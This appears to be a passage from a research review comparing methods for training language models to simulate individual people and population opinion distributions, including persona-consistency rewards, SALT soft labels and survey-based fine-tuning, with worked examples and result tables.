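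A different judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the overall quality of ten conversations per role after training. The patients scored 85% for clarity and 65% for persona quality, but only 40% for adapting to the therapist and 35% for informativeness. There are no matching scores for the original model, so it is unclear whether training caused the low ones. Performance on a separate test of ordinary instruction-following barely changed, with the trained model winning 22.5% of comparisons and the original model 22.9%.

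### Patients who are not allowed to improve

Abdulhai and colleagues raise the main objection to their own method, which is that real people change their minds and adapt to the person they are talking to, so the reward may penalise justified changes.

The design of the judge makes this likely. Suppose the persona is the depressed woman who sleeps badly and doubts that anything will help. After several exchanges about a morning walk, she says, "I tried it twice. I slept a bit better." The judge scores this line without the rest of the conversation, so the line appears to contradict the persona. The reward may well be 0, even if the therapist skilfully brought about the change. Training on enough such verdicts would replace a simulated patient who recovers after one kind remark with one who never improves, and a trainee therapist could learn little from either.

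Showing the judge the whole conversation would let it distinguish a sudden cure from a gradual improvement. It would still need a standard for how quickly patients improve, which has to come from records of real therapy.

### SALT: learning from similar people

Consistency is also the wrong target when the researcher wants to know how opinions are distributed. Ordinary fine-tuning on survey records trains the model to give each person's one recorded answer with certainty. In August 2026, Wang, Chen and Wen published an alternative called SALT (Subjectivity-Adaptive soft-Label Training). It replaces the recorded answer with a soft label, which assigns a share to each possible answer, such as 50%, 33% and 17%, based on the answers of people with similar profiles.

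SALT groups the records by question, so that everyone in a group chose from the same options. An embedding model converts each person's profile into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the two people are. For each person, SALT pools their own answer with those of everyone within a certain radius. The share of pooled answers for each option forms the soft label, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between this label and the model's prediction.

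A wide pool gives a steadier estimate but brings in people who are less alike. Wang, Chen and Wen show that the best radius is larger when answers are more subjective, because it takes more people to estimate a wide spread of answers than a near-certain one. They set it to

r = C × (K_eff / n)^(1/(d + 2)), with K_eff = (Σ √qₖ)².

Here qₖ is the model's current probability for option *k*, *n* is the number of people who answered the question, and *d* is the number of independent ways in which profiles vary, which the researchers estimated at 28. K_eff is roughly the number of options with substantial probability. It is 1 when one option has all the probability and 3 when the probability is split evenly among three. The researchers chose *C* = 0.2 by trial and recalculated the labels every 30 training steps.

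### An example with five neighbours

Suppose 165 residents say how the council should spend the money from the charge on cars: on buses, lower taxes or cycle lanes. One of them is the 55-year-old shopkeeper, who said "buses". These are the five people with the most similar profiles:

| Person | Distance from the shopkeeper | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 0 | Buses |
| Neighbour 1 | 0.150 | Buses |
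| Neighbour 2 | 0.160 | Lower taxes |
| Neighbour 3 | 0.170 | Buses |
| Neighbour 4 | 0.173 | Cycle lanes |
| Neighbour 5 | 0.174 | Lower taxes |

If the model currently predicts 90% buses and 5% for each of the others, K_eff is 1.9 and the radius is 0.1725. The pool then contains the shopkeeper and the first three neighbours, which gives a soft label of 75% buses and 25% lower taxes. If the model is less sure and predicts 40/30/30, K_eff is almost 3 and the radius is 0.1750. The pool now includes all five neighbours, and the label becomes 50% buses, 33% lower taxes and 17% cycle lanes.

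The label determines which forecast training favours. The next table compares two forecasts, using the wider pool for the soft label. A lower loss is better.

| Forecast (buses/lower taxes/cycle lanes) | Loss with the recorded answer only | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 98/1/1 | 0.02 | 1.30 |
| 40/30/30 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

The radius hardly changes, ranging only from 0.169 to 0.175 with three options. In 28 dimensions, though, the largest radius takes in nearly three times as many people as the smallest, if profiles fill the space evenly. The radius therefore also stays well above zero when the model is certain. Wang, Chen and Wen describe SALT as reverting to ordinary training on questions with a near-certain answer, but with these settings that happens only if the person has no close neighbours.

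### The smoothness assumption

SALT assumes that people with similar profiles have similar response distributions. Formally, the TVD between two people's distributions is at most *L* times the distance between their profiles, for some constant *L*. If *L* were 1, the TVD between the shopkeeper's and neighbour 3's distributions would be at most 0.17.

The assumption fails when a single detail sharply changes a person's answer. A neighbour could match the shopkeeper in age, income and education but run a delivery firm, and so disagree about where the money should go. Wang, Chen and Wen accept that pooling can do harm when answers change this abruptly or when the embedding misses details that affect them.

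They don't discuss a related problem. Six people who split three, two and one could all be undecided, or each could hold a firm view. The soft label is the same in both cases, but it describes the shopkeeper correctly only if all six are undecided. With SubjSim, the dataset they use for training and testing, the soft label can also understate uncertainty, because training uses only the option on which each participant placed the most probability balls. If all six people would choose buses 60% of the time, all six recorded answers are "buses" and the soft label for buses is 100%. SALT therefore works to the extent that disagreement between similar people resembles the uncertainty within each of them.

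### Results on SubjSim

Wang, Chen and Wen trained Qwen3-8B on 165 of SubjSim's participants and tested it on the other 28, with the same 100 questions. They measured the distance between the model's predictions and how each participant allocated the balls.

| Training | KL divergence | TVD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.280 | 0.575 |
| DPO | 6.882 | 0.550 |
| PPO | 4.139 | 0.540 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.287 | 0.395 |
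| Pooling everyone who answered the question | 0.388 | 0.307 |
| SALT | 0.288 | 0.272 |

Compared with supervised fine-tuning, SALT reduced KL divergence by 77.6% and TVD by 31.2%. The reduction in KL divergence is so large because fine-tuning on single answers often leaves almost no probability for the other options, which KL divergence penalises heavily. TVD better reflects the practical gain. With SALT, about 27% of the predicted probability was still on the wrong option.

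SALT's advantage was greatest on the most subjective third of the questions, where KL divergence fell by 96.9%. On the least subjective third, ordinary fine-tuning had the lower TVD, as one would expect if SALT adds spread to answers that were already nearly certain.

In the second-last row of the table, which matters most for judging the method, every participant's label was the overall split of answers to the question, whatever the person's profile. Using these labels alone produced 72% of SALT's improvement in TVD over supervised fine-tuning. A researcher who already has 165 people's answers could calculate the same split without a language model. Finding similar people accounts for the smaller part of the gain. The test included no new questions, for which no such split would exist. The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, since they treat 2,800 predictions about 28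 people as independent.

PPO was the best method for keeping patients in character, but it did badly here, raising the fine-tuned model's TVD from 0.395 to 0.540. The results differ because the researchers rewarded different things. In SubjSim the reward favoured one recorded answer per person, so the model was not rewarded for leaving any probability on other answers.

### Fine-tuning on survey results

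Large surveys already publish the shares that SALT has to estimate, at least for groups. For *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) collected 3,362 questions with the answers of 22 American groups, defined by traits such as party, income and education, which gave about 70,000 response distributions. They trained base models so that the probabilities given to the answer letters matched the distributions for 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center.

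They then tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from surveys left out of training, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the Wasserstein distance from the human answers. Unlike TVD, this measure accounts for the order of the options. "Prompting" refers to the best of four prompts for each model.

| Model | New Pew questions: prompting | New Pew questions: tuned | General Social Survey: prompting | General Social Survey: tuned |
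|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Second sample of people | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Training reduced the error by 32% to 40% on the new Pew questions and by 34% to 42% on the General Social Survey. The abstract's figure of up to 46% does not follow from these results. Adding five similar questions with their real results to the prompt helped some models slightly and made others worse, so it was no substitute for training. The best of the tuned models was still about three times as far from the human answers as a second sample of people would be.

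The tuned models also made better use of the group description. In real surveys, people with very different levels of education disagree more than people with similar levels. The tuned Llama-2-7B reproduced this pattern, even for levels of education missing from its training data, but the untuned model did not. More training data would probably reduce error, but slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral-7B's error down from 0.096 to 0.07.

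Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used the World Values Survey in much the same way. They trained on 6,841 distributions from 46 countries and tested on other countries and other questions. Training raised the average score of the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B from 0.61 to 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1 (identical distributions). The tuned model scored about 0.89 on familiar questions in new countries, but 0.78 on new questions.

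As a check, they also replaced the country in each prompt with another chosen at random. The tuned model's average fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so more than four fifths of the improvement remained. The model had mostly learned how people in general spread their answers over a survey question, and much less about particular countries such as Kenya or Peru.

The models also predicted smaller differences between countries than those in the survey. This was true of every model that Cao and colleagues checked for it, tuned or not. Training the instruction-tuned Llama made its predictions for different countries even more alike. A model can thus get better at predicting the spread of opinion within each country while understating the differences between countries.

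### Is the model better than its training data?

A survey team may already have a small sample of answers to the question it is studying. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, point out that fine-tuning a model on such a sample is worthwhile only if the model's estimate is more accurate than the sample. They tested this on five surveys by drawing small samples and treating the full survey as the truth.

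Reporting the sample's own results, without a model, gave an average error of 0.135. Fine-tuning in the style of Suh and colleagues modestly reduced the error to 0.121 with Qwen3-4B and 0.119 with Qwen3-32B, but slightly increased it to 0.139 with Llama-3-8B.

Huang, Li and Shao's own method, distribution shift alignment (DSA), adds a second stage. It estimates how answers shift when one background trait changes, such as living in a town instead of the countryside, and pools this shift over many pairs of groups. The estimate for a group with only a dozen respondents can then draw on data from larger groups. DSA reduced the error to between 0.103 and 0.113, and they calculate that a survey could reach the same accuracy with 53% to 69% less data. The method assumes that each trait has the same effect whatever a person's other traits are, so it would miss a difference of opinion that exists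 between young women and young men but not between older women and older men.

DSA did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on SubjSim, with a TVD of 0.494. Wang, Chen and Wen attribute this to its reliance on a few broad groups, in which everyone shares one target. The training set had only 165 people, so many of those groups must also have been tiny.

### Fine-tuning on experiments

Kolluri and colleagues trained on individual answers from experiments. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses by 400,491 Americans in 210 studies. They trained on 170 studies and tested on the other 40. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for close predictions, so predicting 5 when someone answered 6 on a seven-point scale scores 83%. They again used the Wasserstein distance, calculated separately for each experimental condition.

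| Method | Accuracy | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untuned | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted to reason first | 72.7% | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, supervised fine-tuning | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 73.2% | 0.161 |
| Uniform guess | 61.2% | 0.203 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought the distribution of the model's answers 26% closer to the human one but made predictions of individuals worse. DPO improved the individual predictions most but improved the distribution less than half as much as supervised fine-tuning did. Kolluri and colleagues built the DPO training pairs from a participant's real answer and a different answer that someone else gave in the same condition, so this training rewards the model for distinguishing between people.

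The two goals conflict because the safest guess about any one person is an answer near the middle. Suppose half of a group answers 2 and half answers 6. Predicting 4 for everyone is always two points off, and it makes the group look as if nobody has a strong opinion. Drawing 2 or 6 at random reproduces the group's even split but is four points off half the time. Both methods have an average error of two points here, but when answers cluster in the middle, drawing at random has the larger average error.

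The conflict largely disappeared when the model was trained on other conditions of the same studies. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B then raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.2% and reduced the distance from 0.219 to 0.077. The training data already showed how people answer the question, so the model only had to predict the effect of a new treatment. For a researcher planning several versions of one experiment, these figures are more relevant than those for unseen studies. They still don't establish that the model estimates treatment effects well, since an average distance doesn't show whether the errors cancel between conditions.

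Prompting also came closer to matching training here than in the survey studies. Asking the untuned Qwen model to reason first gave 72% of the improvement in distance that supervised fine-tuning gave, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### A coherent person and a varied population

A model can do well on either of these goals and fail on the other. Suppose 60% of the town's shopkeepers favour the charge on cars. A model trained only to match distributions learns to answer "favour" with probability 0.6. If it draws a new answer each time the question comes up, the totals would still match the town's, but a simulated shopkeeper asked twice would give contradictory answers 48% of the time, making the conversations hard to believe.

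The same thing happens across questions. Say that 60% also want more bus lanes, and in reality the same people favour both. Independent draws would give 36% who favour both, 48% who favour only one and 16% who favour neither. Each question would have a TVD of 0, yet nearly half of the simulated people would hold a combination of views that nobody in the town holds. Suh and colleagues, Cao and colleagues and Wang, Chen and Wen all score one question at a time, so this error would not show up in their results.

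Rewarding persona consistency has the opposite weakness. Most personas don't mention a charge on cars, so the judge can approve any reasonable opinion. A thousand simulated shopkeepers who all oppose the charge, in much the same words, could earn the full reward in every conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues noticed signs of a tradeoff between consistency and variety before any training. Llama's conversations were more varied than Mistral's but less consistent. The study's scores don't measure whether PPO made the patients more alike.

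The two goals are compatible if the simulation draws each person's views once and then keeps them. A researcher could take complete respondents from a survey, write their actual answers into the personas, and train or prompt the model to stick to them. The survey would then supply the variety, while the model would keep each persona coherent. *The Average Patient* provides some support for this, since giving each simulated patient a real respondent's symptoms restored half to two thirds of the missing variation. Keeping personas coherent may not require training either, since the monitoring messages that Leins and colleagues tested slowed persona drift by 87% without changing the model.

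The researcher would learn nothing from this about questions the survey left out, where distribution training could help by supplying the missing opinions. To find out how firmly a simulated person should hold a view, researchers would still have to ask real shopkeepers about the charge at the start and end of a similar conversation and count how many change their minds.
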